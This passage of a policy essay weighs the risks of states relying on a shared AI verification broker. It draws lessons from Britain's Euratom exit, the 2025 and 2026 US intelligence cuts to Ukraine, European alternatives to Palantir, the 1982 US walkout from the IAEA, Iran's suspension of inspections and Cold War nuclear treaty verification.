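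With an AI broker, the rival would have to agree to more than the EU did. Euratom only had to keep inspecting British sites temporarily. To keep serving a departing state, a broker would have to continue collecting data from inside the rival's data centres and passing its findings to a government that was about to leave the deal. The rival might still accept this if it feared what that government might do once it could no longer monitor the rival, but it would probably demand something in return. The departing state would be in a weak position to refuse, because it would already have announced its departure.

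States could avoid that by agreeing on a transition when they set up the broker, before anyone has a reason to leave. For this purpose, the length of the notice period in draft AI treaties matters less than whether monitoring continues until it ends. A rival could still break a promise to allow that monitoring by shutting the broker out of its data centres. A state that didn't trust its rival to keep the promise would have to hire and train staff before giving notice, whereas Britain gave notice first.

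## The 2025 cut in American intelligence to Ukraine and Europe's response

Britain had 45 months between giving notice and losing its Euratom inspectors, but Ukraine lost much of its American intelligence five days after its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarrelled with Donald Trump in the Oval Office. The United States had supplied that intelligence through three years of war with Russia, and in March 2025 it stopped for about a week to push Ukraine into peace talks. In this case the supplier ended the arrangement, whereas the argument about brokers concerns a customer that wants to leave, but in both cases a state has to manage without a source it relied on.

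### Six days in March

After the quarrel on February 28, the Trump administration froze weapons deliveries to Ukraine. On March 5, CIA director John Ratcliffe and national security adviser Mike Waltz confirmed that the administration had also paused intelligence sharing. Semafor's *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine* quoted Ratcliffe as saying the reason was Trump's doubt about Zelensky's commitment to the peace process. Waltz said Trump would consider restoring help if the parties arranged peace talks and took some unspecified confidence-building measures.

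The extent of the cut was never clear. One source in a Cyprus Mail (2025) report said "everything" had stopped, including the data Ukraine used to aim at Russian targets, while another said the cut was only partial. An American military official told CNN (2025) that Ukraine was getting fewer surveillance flights and less satellite coverage.

The two governments met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on March 11. According to the *Joint Statement of Ukrainian and American delegations following their meeting in Jeddah* (President of Ukraine, 2025), Ukraine was ready to accept an immediate 30-day ceasefire if Russia did too. Both presidents agreed to conclude a deal on Ukraine's minerals as soon as possible. In return, the United States would immediately lift its pause on intelligence sharing and resume military aid.

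Calder Walton, a historian of intelligence interviewed in Belfer Center's *U.S.-Ukraine Intelligence Sharing*, thought the pause was a key part of a successful effort to force Ukraine to negotiate. How much it contributed is hard to say, because the weapons freeze also put pressure on Ukraine. Zelensky had also announced on March 4 that he was ready to negotiate, and another American military official told CNN that the United States was still sharing some intelligence that day. Ukraine changed its position within days, but its main concession required little of it unless Russia agreed to stop fighting, which Russia had still not done in October 2026.

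Past American behaviour gave Ukraine little reason to expect the pause. Just Security's *What Just Happened* explains that Washington usually cuts off a partner because it fears for its secrets or objects to how the partner uses them, and that earlier administrations of both parties had avoided using intelligence as a bargaining chip. It adds that the United States also stood to lose intelligence on Russia that Ukraine collects and others can't easily get. Ukraine could withhold that intelligence in return, but this evidently wasn't enough to deter the pause.

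### What Ukraine could still see

Accounts from that week disagree about how much the cut hurt Ukraine. Soldiers and commanders along the front told the Kyiv Independent it had made little or no difference to them (*‘We will adapt’ — Ukraine’s soldiers say after US intel cut*). But Maksym, an intelligence soldier quoted in *The Counteroffensive*, a newsletter article republished by the Kyiv Independent, said the troops were "somewhat 'blind'" without American satellite images. A source told CNN that losing the intelligence along with military and foreign aid "pretty much guarantees a Russian victory".

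These people were mostly talking about different kinds of intelligence.

| Function | What Ukraine could use instead | Reported effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line reconnaissance | Its own drones, patrols and battlefield-tracking software | Little or none |
| Warning of missile attacks | Its own long-range radars | Less time to prepare and take shelter |
| Long-range targeting | Its own drones and satellites | Disputed |
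| Commercial satellite images | Two satellites of its own, one from Germany, some French help | Fewer and less frequent pictures |

Ukraine did its own front-line reconnaissance. An artilleryman fighting in Russia's Kursk region said he got his intelligence from his drones, and the army had Delta, a Ukrainian-made system for tracking events on the battlefield. Yurii Fedorenko, who commanded a drone regiment, was sure the front would cope. But he added that an army also needs to track the enemy's production and supplies far behind the front, and Ukraine's own tools covered only part of that distance.

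Ukraine depended on the United States most for missile warning. Viktor Kevliuk, a retired Ukrainian officer, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's air defences usually keep their long-range radars off so that Russia can't locate them. Crews switch the radars on when American satellites detect a launch. Without that warning, a crew must either expose its radar for hours or risk reacting too late. Sweden had promised two radar aircraft that could detect activity 300 kilometres inside Russia, but some ten months later they had not arrived.

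On March 8 Russia attacked Odesa with missiles and drones, hitting the port and civilian targets. The newsletter lists this attack among the harms of the pause. It may be right, but Russia had been bombarding Ukrainian cities while Ukraine was receiving the intelligence, and nobody has published an estimate of how many people earlier warnings would have saved that week.

Experts disagreed about how the cut would affect long-range targeting. Mykhailo Samus, a Ukrainian military analyst, thought it was unlikely to threaten strikes deep inside Russia, because Ukraine had its own satellites and its drones could see at least a couple of hundred kilometres. Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a satellite bought with public donations had taken more than 4,000 images of Russian facilities. Oleksii Teplukhin, who ran a Ukrainian AI company, thought such pauses severely hindered these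 strikes. He said that to destroy an oil depot, planners need to know what was there last week and exactly where the critical equipment is.

Both could be right for a short pause. A refinery doesn't move, so planners can work from old pictures of it until they gradually go out of date. American weapons were a more immediate problem. HIMARS, a rocket launcher that Ukraine used against supply routes and ammunition depots, relies heavily on American data, and during the pause its crews had to find targets with drones. Walton warned that nobody can simply switch such a weapon to another country's intelligence.

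The United States also restricted Ukraine's access to images from Maxar, an American company whose satellites can photograph an important site every three or four hours. Ukraine could have bought images elsewhere at a high price, but few other suppliers could match Maxar's frequency and detail. If a state leaving an AI broker plans to rely on commercial images, as earlier parts of this argument assumed, it would need to check which government licenses the seller, because that government could restrict access.

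According to the newsletter, the news outlet Politico estimated that 80% of Ukraine's intelligence came from abroad, mostly from the United States, though the exact sources are unclear. It's also hard to know what the percentage measures. A drone video of one trench and a satellite alert about a missile heading for Kyiv are both intelligence, but losing the alert matters far more, even if the army has a thousand such videos.

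People's positions probably affected their accounts too. Serving soldiers have reasons to sound confident in public, and American officials who saw the pause as a betrayal had reasons to stress the damage. Still, the accounts are fairly consistent that Ukraine managed well where it had built its own tools during the war and badly where it needed satellites it had never owned. The six-day pause was too short to show what a permanent cut would have done, though Walton expected one to be catastrophic.

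### What Europe would have to replace

Samus told the Kyiv Independent that American intelligence was replaceable and that Ukraine's European partners had some of the same capabilities. Three months later, Luigi Scazzieri of the EU's Institute for Security Studies was much less optimistic. *Plugging the gap* (Scazzieri, 2025) cited an estimate that Europe could replace American spending on military support for Ukraine by raising its own by just 0.12% of GDP, but intelligence and communications would be the hardest things to replace, whatever Europe was willing to pay.

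The United States had 263 military satellites to Europe's 44. It ran them as one system, while European governments mostly ran theirs separately, so Europe couldn't watch the whole front continuously or pass on what it saw as quickly. For communications, Ukraine relied on about 40,000 terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Starlink had about 7,000 satellites, compared with 650 for the Franco-British company Eutelsat. The EU's planned network, IRIS, would not be operating until 2030 and would provide communications, not imagery.

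Scazzieri suggested that European governments could improve matters quickly by coordinating what their existing satellites observe. Another suggestion was to buy American weapons for Ukraine, partly to keep some American intelligence flowing. This would give the supplier a reason to continue, much as tying a broker's funding to its membership might, but it would also give the supplier something else to withhold. In October 2026, according to two European officials, Washington threatened to suspend both the weapons purchases and the intelligence.

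Europe's progress was uneven by early 2026. For *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Ruitenberg (2026) surveyed 16 experts at European research institutes about defending Europe itself without American help. Most thought Europe could have enough military satellite communications, surveillance drones and long-range weapons within five years. Strong air and missile defences might take five to ten years. Satellite intelligence was among the capabilities that European allies lacked or had little of.

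Officials have cited the Ukrainian episode as a reason to spend more. In *Europe's push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market*, Ruitenberg (2026) reported from an industry conference that September, where Guillaume de la Brosse, a defence official at the European Commission, said that Ukraine had taught Europe not to rely on "solutions you don't control". He wanted the EU or its members to own a minimum set of satellites, and European companies to be able to supply the rest. Germany was already buying satellite data for its brigade in Lithuania from ICEYE and Rheinmetall, under a contract that made the companies bear the risk of an interruption. Poland, Bulgaria and Finland were working with a French supplier.

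The March 2025 halt was only one reason people gave. They also mentioned restrictions on Starlink in Ukraine and on satellite images of the Middle East in 2026, and the EU had been planning IRIS before any of this. Novaspace, the consultancy that organised the conference, expects the number of military surveillance satellites to more than quadruple by 2035, but that forecast isn't limited to Europe, and many attendees sell satellites. It is safer to say that the cut strengthened an existing movement.

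Building this capacity is also slow. A government that ordered satellites the day after the Jeddah meeting could not have gained much capacity from them by the next crisis. Most of these countries are building a capacity they never had, which may take longer than restoring a service closed ten years ago, since a state that closed one might still have the buildings and some of the people.

### Dependence in analysis software

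A government can own all the satellites it needs and still depend on a foreign company to interpret the images. Palantir, an American firm, sells Maven, an AI system that combines data from many sources to identify threats and suggest actions, including attacks. Ukraine has used Maven widely against Russia, and the Pentagon has adopted it as its core military software.

Germany has decided not to buy Palantir's system for now. Thomas Daum, head of the German military's cyber command, wanted its functions but ruled out letting a company's staff into the national database (Reuters, April 2026, *Germany’s military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*). By July, France and Germany had signed a declaration promising a sovereign European alternative, with the French system Arcadia as its starting point (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*).

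*European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post in November 2026, describes the state of that search.

| Country | Plan | Target |
|---|---|---|
| France | Arcadia, built by several suppliers | Ready for use in the field by mid-2027 |
| Germany | A shortlist of a few systems, without Palantir | About 80% of what is needed within a year |
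| Netherlands | Replace the Palantir software it now uses with Dutch and other European products | Within two years |

These dates are much sooner than those for satellites, which suggests that dependence on software is easier to end. But they are promises, and The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* gave a slower German timetable, with a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full deployment in 2028. Some officials told Reuters that no European product yet matches Palantir's scale and experience, and NATO's top commander said he had found nothing else that combined such varied data so flexibly. The source who described the German shortlist accepted that its systems would be less capable than Palantir's but thought they would be good enough.

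States relying on an AI broker would face the same trade-off, accepting a worse tool in exchange for control. An independent service that could do 80% of the broker's analysis might be good enough to check the broker's verdicts, but the missing 20% could be the part needed to catch a careful cheat.

Replacing a supplier can also create a new dependence. German officials worry that adopting Arcadia would tie them to France, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, and Germany is building its own platform in parallel. The Dutch procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, thought Europe's knowledge was plentiful but badly fragmented. Separate national systems would worsen that fragmentation, though they would let each government check the others' results against its own. Independent analysts are less of a check if they use the same software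 or AI model as the body they are checking.

### Missing warnings in October 2026

Nineteen months after the first cut, Ukraine still relied on the United States for warnings of incoming ballistic missiles. Relations between the two presidents had soured again, this time over Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries, which Trump blamed for record American diesel prices. On October 12, 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* relayed a CNN report of the threat, described by two European officials, to cut off both unless Ukraine stopped its deep strikes on Russian energy sites.

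That night five ballistic missiles hit Kyiv, and Zelensky said Ukraine's partners had given no warning. Trump denied that sharing had stopped. PBS News' *Ukraine had no intelligence from partners about missiles headed to Kyiv* (2026) quoted a senior Ukrainian official who had heard the lapse described as a "failure", perhaps due to something like the weather. DeCamp's *Zelensky Says Ukraine’s Backers Didn’t Provide Early Warning on Russian Missile Launch* (2026) reported that the same thing happened the next night, and that other Ukrainian officials played it down because allies had missed launches before.

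The accounts then became harder to reconcile. On October 14, Ukrainian officials said the United States appeared to have stopped sharing some important intelligence (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*). The same day, the Washington Post reported a threat to end all sharing immediately (summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine, *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries*). Four days later, Zelensky thanked the United States on American television for restoring the warnings (EconoTimes, *US Resumes Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine After Brief Pause*). Within hours, Kyiv got no warning of the first of two waves of missiles. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, denied any pause and pointed to a recent software problem in Ukraine's own warning system (Katola, 2026, *Kyiv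 gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*). On October 20, Zelensky again announced that the warnings were back (Murdoch, 2026, *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*).

Washington may have been carrying out its threat, or a system may have failed at a bad time. A government with its own launch-detecting satellites could have narrowed down the cause by comparing its own detections with the data it received. Ukraine had no such satellites and could only compare the official explanations. This uncertainty may even benefit a supplier, because it can put pressure on a customer and deny doing so.

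The episode also shows that a state that suffers a shock may gain little from it. Ukraine was at war, short of money and under attack from the missiles it needed to detect. It was pursuing European alternatives to American air defences and Starlink, according to Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026), but these were still only being discussed and planned. Governments elsewhere in Europe had more time and money to act on Ukraine's experience.

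### Failures that nobody sees

The Ukrainian case supports both the worry about dependence and an argument against it. Ukraine's dependence gave the United States the kind of influence that Hirschman described in 1945, and that influence took effect within days. But the cut also alarmed other customers, who began paying for replacements. If states always reacted this way, a broker that exploited its customers' dependence would tend to reduce it.

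The March 2025 cut was unusually easy to react to. It began on a known date, and the officials responsible confirmed it on television and gave their reasons. In October 2026 the cause was in doubt, but people in Kyiv still knew that a warning had failed to arrive, because missiles came without one. A biased AI broker would keep sending reports, and a state that could no longer check them would not notice the bias.

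Even genuine breakdowns become a weaker safeguard as a broker improves, because they happen less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broker has a 20% chance each year of failing badly enough to alarm its members. The chance of at least one alarm over eight years is then 83%, but it falls to 15% if the yearly chance is 2%. In the earlier example, the state would have lost almost three quarters of its staff by the end of eight years. A somewhat unreliable broker might therefore leave its members better prepared to do without it.

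The search for alternatives to Palantir is a partial counterexample, because European governments began it even though no one had switched the software off. Trouble with one kind of technology can evidently make buyers nervous about another, so a broker's members might lose confidence in it after some other AI system failed. But those European governments already distrusted Washington, and Germany had a specific objection about access to its data. It would take more to make a broker's members suspicious, because they would have set it up on the basis that they all trusted it more than they trusted one another.

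The comparison has other limits. The United States was a single supplier with its own aims in the war, and one president could decide to stop sharing. A jointly run broker might need several states to agree before it cut off a member, though a rival could get a similar result by closing its data centres to the broker. A six-day cut also matters far more to a city under missile attack than to a government checking compliance with a treaty. In the lock-in model, six days without any capacity is less than 2% of a blind year, so a short cut would give the supplier of a peacetime monitor much less leverage.

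Above all, Ukraine had never owned satellites that detect missile launches, so it had no such service of its own to let decay. The case is therefore evidence about the harm of losing a source, but not about whether relying on one causes a state's own capacity to decline. If anything, Ukraine's own intelligence grew while it was receiving American help. Ukraine had an enemy at the front and an obvious use for every drone, incentives that a state with a good broker and a quiet rival would lack.

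States could create the shock themselves by keeping the broker's reports from their analysts for one month a year, having them assess the rival from national sources alone, and then comparing their assessment with the broker's. A government would not need anyone's permission to do this, and while there was still time to hire, ministers would find out which questions their own service could no longer answer. The exercise would reveal decay in the service much more reliably than bias in the broker's reports, since a disagreement could mean that either the broker or the analysts were wrong.

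## Threats to leave the International Atomic Energy Agency

If such an exercise convinced a government that the broker was treating it unfairly, the government could threaten to leave. The argument about dependence assumes that the people who run a shared monitor behave better when a member can credibly threaten to leave. Two disputes at the IAEA have seriously tested this assumption. In 1982 the agency's largest contributor walked out over a vote and stopped paying. Since 2025 Iran has kept inspectors away from its most important nuclear sites.

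### The American walkout of 1982

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a research reactor near Baghdad. The IAEA had been inspecting the site and found no sign of military use. Several members wanted to punish Israel, and that September the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all members, agreed to consider suspending Israel at the next meeting.

Roger Kirk, then the American ambassador to the agency, recounted what followed in *The Suspension of US Participation in the IAEA*, an essay the IAEA published. Washington told other governments well in advance that if the conference suspended Israel, the American delegation would leave and the United States would reassess its part in the agency. Suspension required a two-thirds majority, and Israel's opponents gave up on it when they saw they would fall short. They then tried to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, the documents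 that entitle delegates to take part, because that needed only a simple majority.

The American delegates had instructions to condemn a measure against Israel but do nothing more. On the morning of September 24, 1982, two hours before the vote, Washington told them to walk out if it passed. Kirk remembered running around the café to warn other delegates, many of whom had orders from home to vote against Israel and no time to ask for new ones.

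The roll calls in IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) show how close the result was.

| Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject Israel's credentials (first count) | 40 | 40 | 6 |
| Overturn the ruling that Madagascar's late vote counted | 37 | 40 | 9 |
| Reject Israel's credentials (with Madagascar's vote) | 41 | 40 | 6 |
| Adopt the amended report on credentials | 41 | 39 | 5 |

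After the president of the conference announced that the motion had failed on a tie, the delegate of Madagascar asked for his "yes" to count. The agency's legal director advised that it should, the president agreed, and an American appeal against the ruling failed. The Americans then left. According to *Nuclear walkout*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial from that October, 15 other nations joined them.

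The vote had almost no practical effect on Israel, which remained a member. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*, it applied only to a conference that had an hour left. The United States nevertheless stopped its payments and its participation in the agency's work.

### What the agency gave up to get the Americans back

Earlier that afternoon, the conference had approved the members' contributions for 1983. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Members' Contributions for 1983* (1982) put the American share at 25.9% of $82.2m, or about $21.3m, and Madagascar's at $6,008. The United States was due to pay more than the next two contributors, the Soviet Union and Japan, combined.

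Kirk reported that the agency was soon running down its cash reserves, that its appeals to other large contributors for early payment brought in very little, and that technical meetings suffered without American experts. He thought the agency would have to make severe cuts by the second quarter of 1983. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the money would last until November, but it also expected cutbacks if the Americans stayed away for long.

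American officials tried to use this pressure. The minutes of a meeting that November, the State Department's *IG on IAEA Reassessment* (1982), describe the "basic problem" as how to change the attitude of the agency's staff and most member states. The officials had just convinced their British counterparts that the United States would not be back in time for a committee meeting later that month.

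By January the same group had unanimously decided that the United States should return. The State Department's *Interagency Group Meeting on IAEA Reassessment* (1983) includes a draft report to President Reagan arguing that the agency's safeguards were critical to American security and that no workable alternative existed or could be built soon.

Congress had meanwhile made returning harder. In December it barred payments to the agency until its Board of Governors, then 34 states, certified that Israel could participate fully. Several governments on the Board did not recognise Israel, and American diplomats found that no resolution acceptable to Congress would pass.

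They settled on something less formal. At the Board's meeting in February 1983, Hans Blix, the agency's director general, mentioned in a routine report that Israel was a fully participating member. The chairman, a Czechoslovak diplomat whose government did not recognise Israel, said he took it that the Board accepted the report, and nobody objected. Blix wrote to Washington to confirm this, Reagan decided to lift the boycott (The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983)), and payments resumed soon afterwards.

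The agency had conceded very little. Blix had already told Washington in October that Israel remained a member and could take part in the agency's activities, so the Board only had to stay silent when he repeated this. The credentials vote stood. One Washington source told the Monitor that the walkout had "backfired", and a member of the agency's staff thought it had led to more political manoeuvring.

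The walkout may have made later American threats more believable. A month later, the UN's telecommunications body rejected a motion to exclude Israel after the United States threatened to leave the meeting and withdraw its funds (JTA's *State Department Pleased That Itu Rejected Move to Suspend Israel* (1982)). In 1985 the IAEA averted another American walkout over a motion for sanctions on Israel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Atom Agency Asks End to Nuclear Ties With S. Africa*. But the motion that led to the first walkout had passed by only one vote, so the later motions might have failed anyway.

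Kirk concluded that a threat has to come early. He believed the advance warning had been instrumental in stopping Israel's suspension, and that even one more hour would probably have won the one or two votes needed on the credentials. He is probably right about the credentials, but the suspension was much easier to stop, because it needed two thirds of the votes and Israel's opponents could get barely half.

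### Why Washington could afford to be absent

The United States could stay away for five months because the agency kept inspecting other countries. American security depended on those inspections, and the United States benefited from them without attending meetings. It also had its own intelligence agencies, which were preparing an assessment of the safeguards system during the boycott (Heymann, in *Assessment of the IAEA and US Interests*).

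Staying away permanently would have done much more damage. The United States relied on the agency's safeguards, and its absence was weakening them. A congressional source told the Monitor that American national laboratories did the key research on improving safeguards and would break up their teams if funding did not resume by April 1.

A member that walked out on an AI broker might not get through even five months without difficulty. The broker could stop sending it reports on the first day, and a state with no service of its own would have nothing to replace them. A founding treaty could prevent this by entitling members to reports during a dispute, though other members might object to supplying a state that had stopped paying.

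The episode only partly fits the argument about dependence. The third step of that argument is that a state with no good alternative cannot credibly threaten to leave. In January 1983 the United States, which had the world's best intelligence capabilities, privately concluded that it had no alternative to the IAEA. Yet governments hostile to Israel were still working to bring the United States back because they wanted its money and experts. American influence came mainly from what the agency stood to lose, and much less from the country's ability to manage alone.

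The case is also poor evidence on whether a threat makes a monitor more accurate or fair, because the United States was complaining about how other members had voted and did not accuse the inspectors of bias. An archival study summarised in the Belfer Center's *The Reagan administration’s policies toward Israel and the IAEA* found that the administration still wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and was trying to keep that policy in line with its wider foreign policy.

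### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the following month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. Iran did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, repeated that it would honour its obligations for as long as it remained a party.

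Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by then. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but Iran had not disclosed what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

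At the Board's meeting on November 19, 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran had already told the agency that they could not discuss monitoring while Iran faced military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026)). Iran had reason for concern, since attacks had hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on February 28, 2026.

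When the United States walked out in 1982, it withheld money and expertise, whereas Iran withholds access for inspectors, a loss that falls on other governments. The four Western powers have some of the best satellites and intelligence services in the world, yet they told the Board that the agency had lost track of the uranium a year and a half earlier. They may know more than they admit in public, but more spending on their own intelligence services would not have given them the right to enter an Iranian tunnel and weigh what was inside.

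Iran has so far gained little by keeping inspectors out. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting them back, but also called verification there "critical" and wanted it "without further delay". Sixteen months after the law passed, Baghaei was still complaining that the agency would not name "military aggression" as the main cause of the disruption. Keeping inspectors out also did not protect Iran from a second round of attacks. Uncertainty about the uranium gives Iran leverage, but it also lets Iran's enemies assume the worst, as American analysts did about Iraq after the inspectors left in 1998.

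Iran could also bar IAEA inspectors without losing any information about its rivals, because it did not rely on the agency to watch Israel or the United States. Members of an AI broker, by contrast, would rely on its findings about their rivals as well as being inspected themselves. Even a government that had let all its analysts go could still threaten to shut its data centres to the broker, because doing so takes no expertise. The argument about dependence overlooks this threat because it assumes that a state loses its leverage when it loses its own verification capacity.

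Carrying out that threat would still be dangerous for a state without its own satellites and analysts. Its rival would probably shut the broker out in return, and the state would then have no way to judge what the rival was doing, making it harder to manage any confrontation it had started.

### How often threats to leave work

American threats and Iranian suspensions are unusual, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when other states threaten to leave an organisation. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) covers 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About 80% were withdrawals, and in the rest the organisation suspended the member. There have been three or four withdrawals a year, with no recent increase.

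By some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. Some of these threats may have succeeded, since a government may drop a threat after getting what it wanted, so 90% is not the failure rate. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, but stayed after negotiating lower costs. A government may also give up after getting nothing, and it is unlikely to publicize that.

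It is harder to establish how often threats bring reform, because each case requires judging whether the reform would have happened anyway. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give the example of President Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO, after which other members sped up their defence spending. But those members had agreed to the spending target in 2014, so the threat may only have made them move towards it faster.

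The benefits seem to go mainly to powerful states. In a statistical study of 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski and a co-author found that departures in general did not cause an organisation to end, though the departure of a founding member could hasten its end. When economically powerful states left, reform or their return often followed. *Between Crisis and Revival*, which studied regional organisations, found that the changes that followed threats and departures often strengthened the organisation. An organisation's leaders may therefore have less reason to fear a departure than the member hopes.

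About half of the states that withdraw eventually return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think states usually withdraw as a last attempt to negotiate, when their preferences have drifted away from those of other members or their power is declining. A declining state expects to have less influence later, so it has reason to act now. By the same logic, if a broker served several AI powers, the one falling behind would be more likely to threaten to leave, and it might also have the least money to keep up its own services.

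These figures cover organisations of every kind. The American government's recent list of departures includes bodies that deal with tropical timber and with lead and zinc. A state can quit the timber body and return a few years later having lost little, because membership does not help it monitor a rival's weapons. A state that left an arms control monitor might also get its seat back, but it could never collect the evidence it missed while it was away.

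### Money, appointments, votes and appeals

Members have other ways to hold a monitor to account, most of which don't depend on being able to leave. The IAEA's budget needs a two-thirds majority in both the Board and the General Conference, so a little over a third of the votes in either can block it (Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2020)). But members that blocked the budget would also cut off money for inspections they wanted.

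A single large contributor can put pressure on the agency. According to GAO, the audit office of the American Congress, the United States paid $105m of the agency's regular budget of about $418m in 2022, almost the same share as forty years earlier. It also provided $31m in cash and other help for safeguards. An AI broker might be harder to influence this way if it needed few staff and ran cheaply, because no member's contribution would matter much. But a member that supplied its chips or electricity would have a great deal of power over it.

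Appointments give minorities some protection too. The director general needs the votes of two thirds of the Board, and in 1981 neither a Philippine nor a West German candidate could win that many after months of campaigning. The Board finally chose Blix, a Swedish diplomat, on the last day of the General Conference (IAEA). A third of the Board could block a candidate it distrusted. For a broker, the equivalent would be a minority veto over who maintains the software and each new version of it.

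Votes matter most to small states. In the General Conference, Madagascar's vote counted as much as that of the United States, which paid about 3,500 times more. But a majority can also use its votes against a small member. Israel's opponents lacked the two-thirds majority needed to suspend it, so they used a procedure that required only a simple majority. Any AI broker with different voting thresholds for different decisions would be open to the same manoeuvre.

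A state accused by a monitor needs a way to contest the finding, but arms control treaties seem weak on this point. In 2026 a small team at an AI safety hackathon coded 128 arms control agreements for their inspection authority, the burden they imposed, and the power they gave to challenge a finding. Inspection authority and burden rose almost together, while the power to challenge lagged behind both. Multilateral treaties offered more consultation than bilateral ones but weaker inspection powers.

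This evidence is modest because it comes from a hackathon and the coding records only whether a treaty contains a mechanism, not who has used it or against whom. By that measure, the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild, although it puts the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons. The pattern is still plausible, because states negotiating an agreement worry more about detecting violations than about clearing innocent states.

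Another weakness was that the delegates who decided appeals had a stake in the outcome. When the United States contested the ruling on Madagascar's vote in 1982, the appeal went to the same delegates who had just split over Israel. They split in much the same way, and the appeal failed. A state that disputed a broker's finding would want a panel whose members had no such stake.

### Which states could use exit as leverage

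In 1982, 74 of the IAEA's 110 members paid a reduced rate for safeguards. Together they were due to pay about $474,000 towards safeguards in 1983, or 1.6% of the cost, so two thirds of the membership could have left at once without much effect on the safeguards budget. Israel was not among the 74, but it paid only 0.26% of the agency's whole budget. Its influence came from having an ally that paid a quarter.

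Iran, India, Pakistan, Brazil and Argentina were among the 74. Their money hardly mattered, but they had nuclear facilities that other governments wanted the agency to inspect. Most of the rest had neither money nor important sites, so their threats to leave would have been weak however many analysts they employed. A broker would probably have many members like this. A small country with an important chip factory might be an exception, since access to the factory could matter more than the country's size.

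A small state with nothing to withhold therefore loses no exit leverage when it lets its verification service decline. But losing the evidence to back its complaints may hurt it more than it would hurt a great power, because its only influence comes from complaints, votes and allies. Such a state has an especially strong case for keeping a small audit team, perhaps shared with its neighbours.

Losing national verification capacity most weakens a state's threat to leave when its departure would hurt others but would also leave it unable to verify what they are doing. Two rivals would both be in that position if they opened their data centres to the same broker and let their own verification services decline.

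## Nuclear treaties under which states kept their own means of checking

For more than fifty years from 1972, Washington and Moscow limited their missiles by treaty without ever handing the checking to anyone else. The 187 states that have signed the nuclear test ban treaty do share a monitor, but it sends them its raw data and they decide what the data mean. Both arrangements worked better than American intelligence on Iraq, and they are the best evidence that states can share verification without losing the ability to do it themselves.

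### Satellites first, inspectors later

Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, traces the legal protection of monitoring satellites to two agreements of 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and SALT I was an interim deal on the missiles themselves. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side would check compliance with its own "national technical means", such as satellites, and would not interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them.

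Before these clauses, photographing a missile field by satellite was spying. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the clauses made such surveillance legal. All seven bans on concealment in their database are in bilateral treaties. Some draft AI treaties copy the idea.

Satellites could count silos and submarines but couldn't see inside a missile. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which put thirty American inspectors beside the factory in Votkinsk, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads, though someone had to stand near the missile to use it.

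Inspections supplied new information, but satellites remained the main source. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the two countries collected most of the information they needed with their own technical means, and treaties since the 1980s added data exchanges, notifications and inspections to confirm it.

New START, in force from February 2011, was the last of these treaties. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 1,550 warheads on them. Each government sent the other its totals twice a year and reported changes in between. Each also gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*). On up to ten of these, the hosts declared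 how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads.

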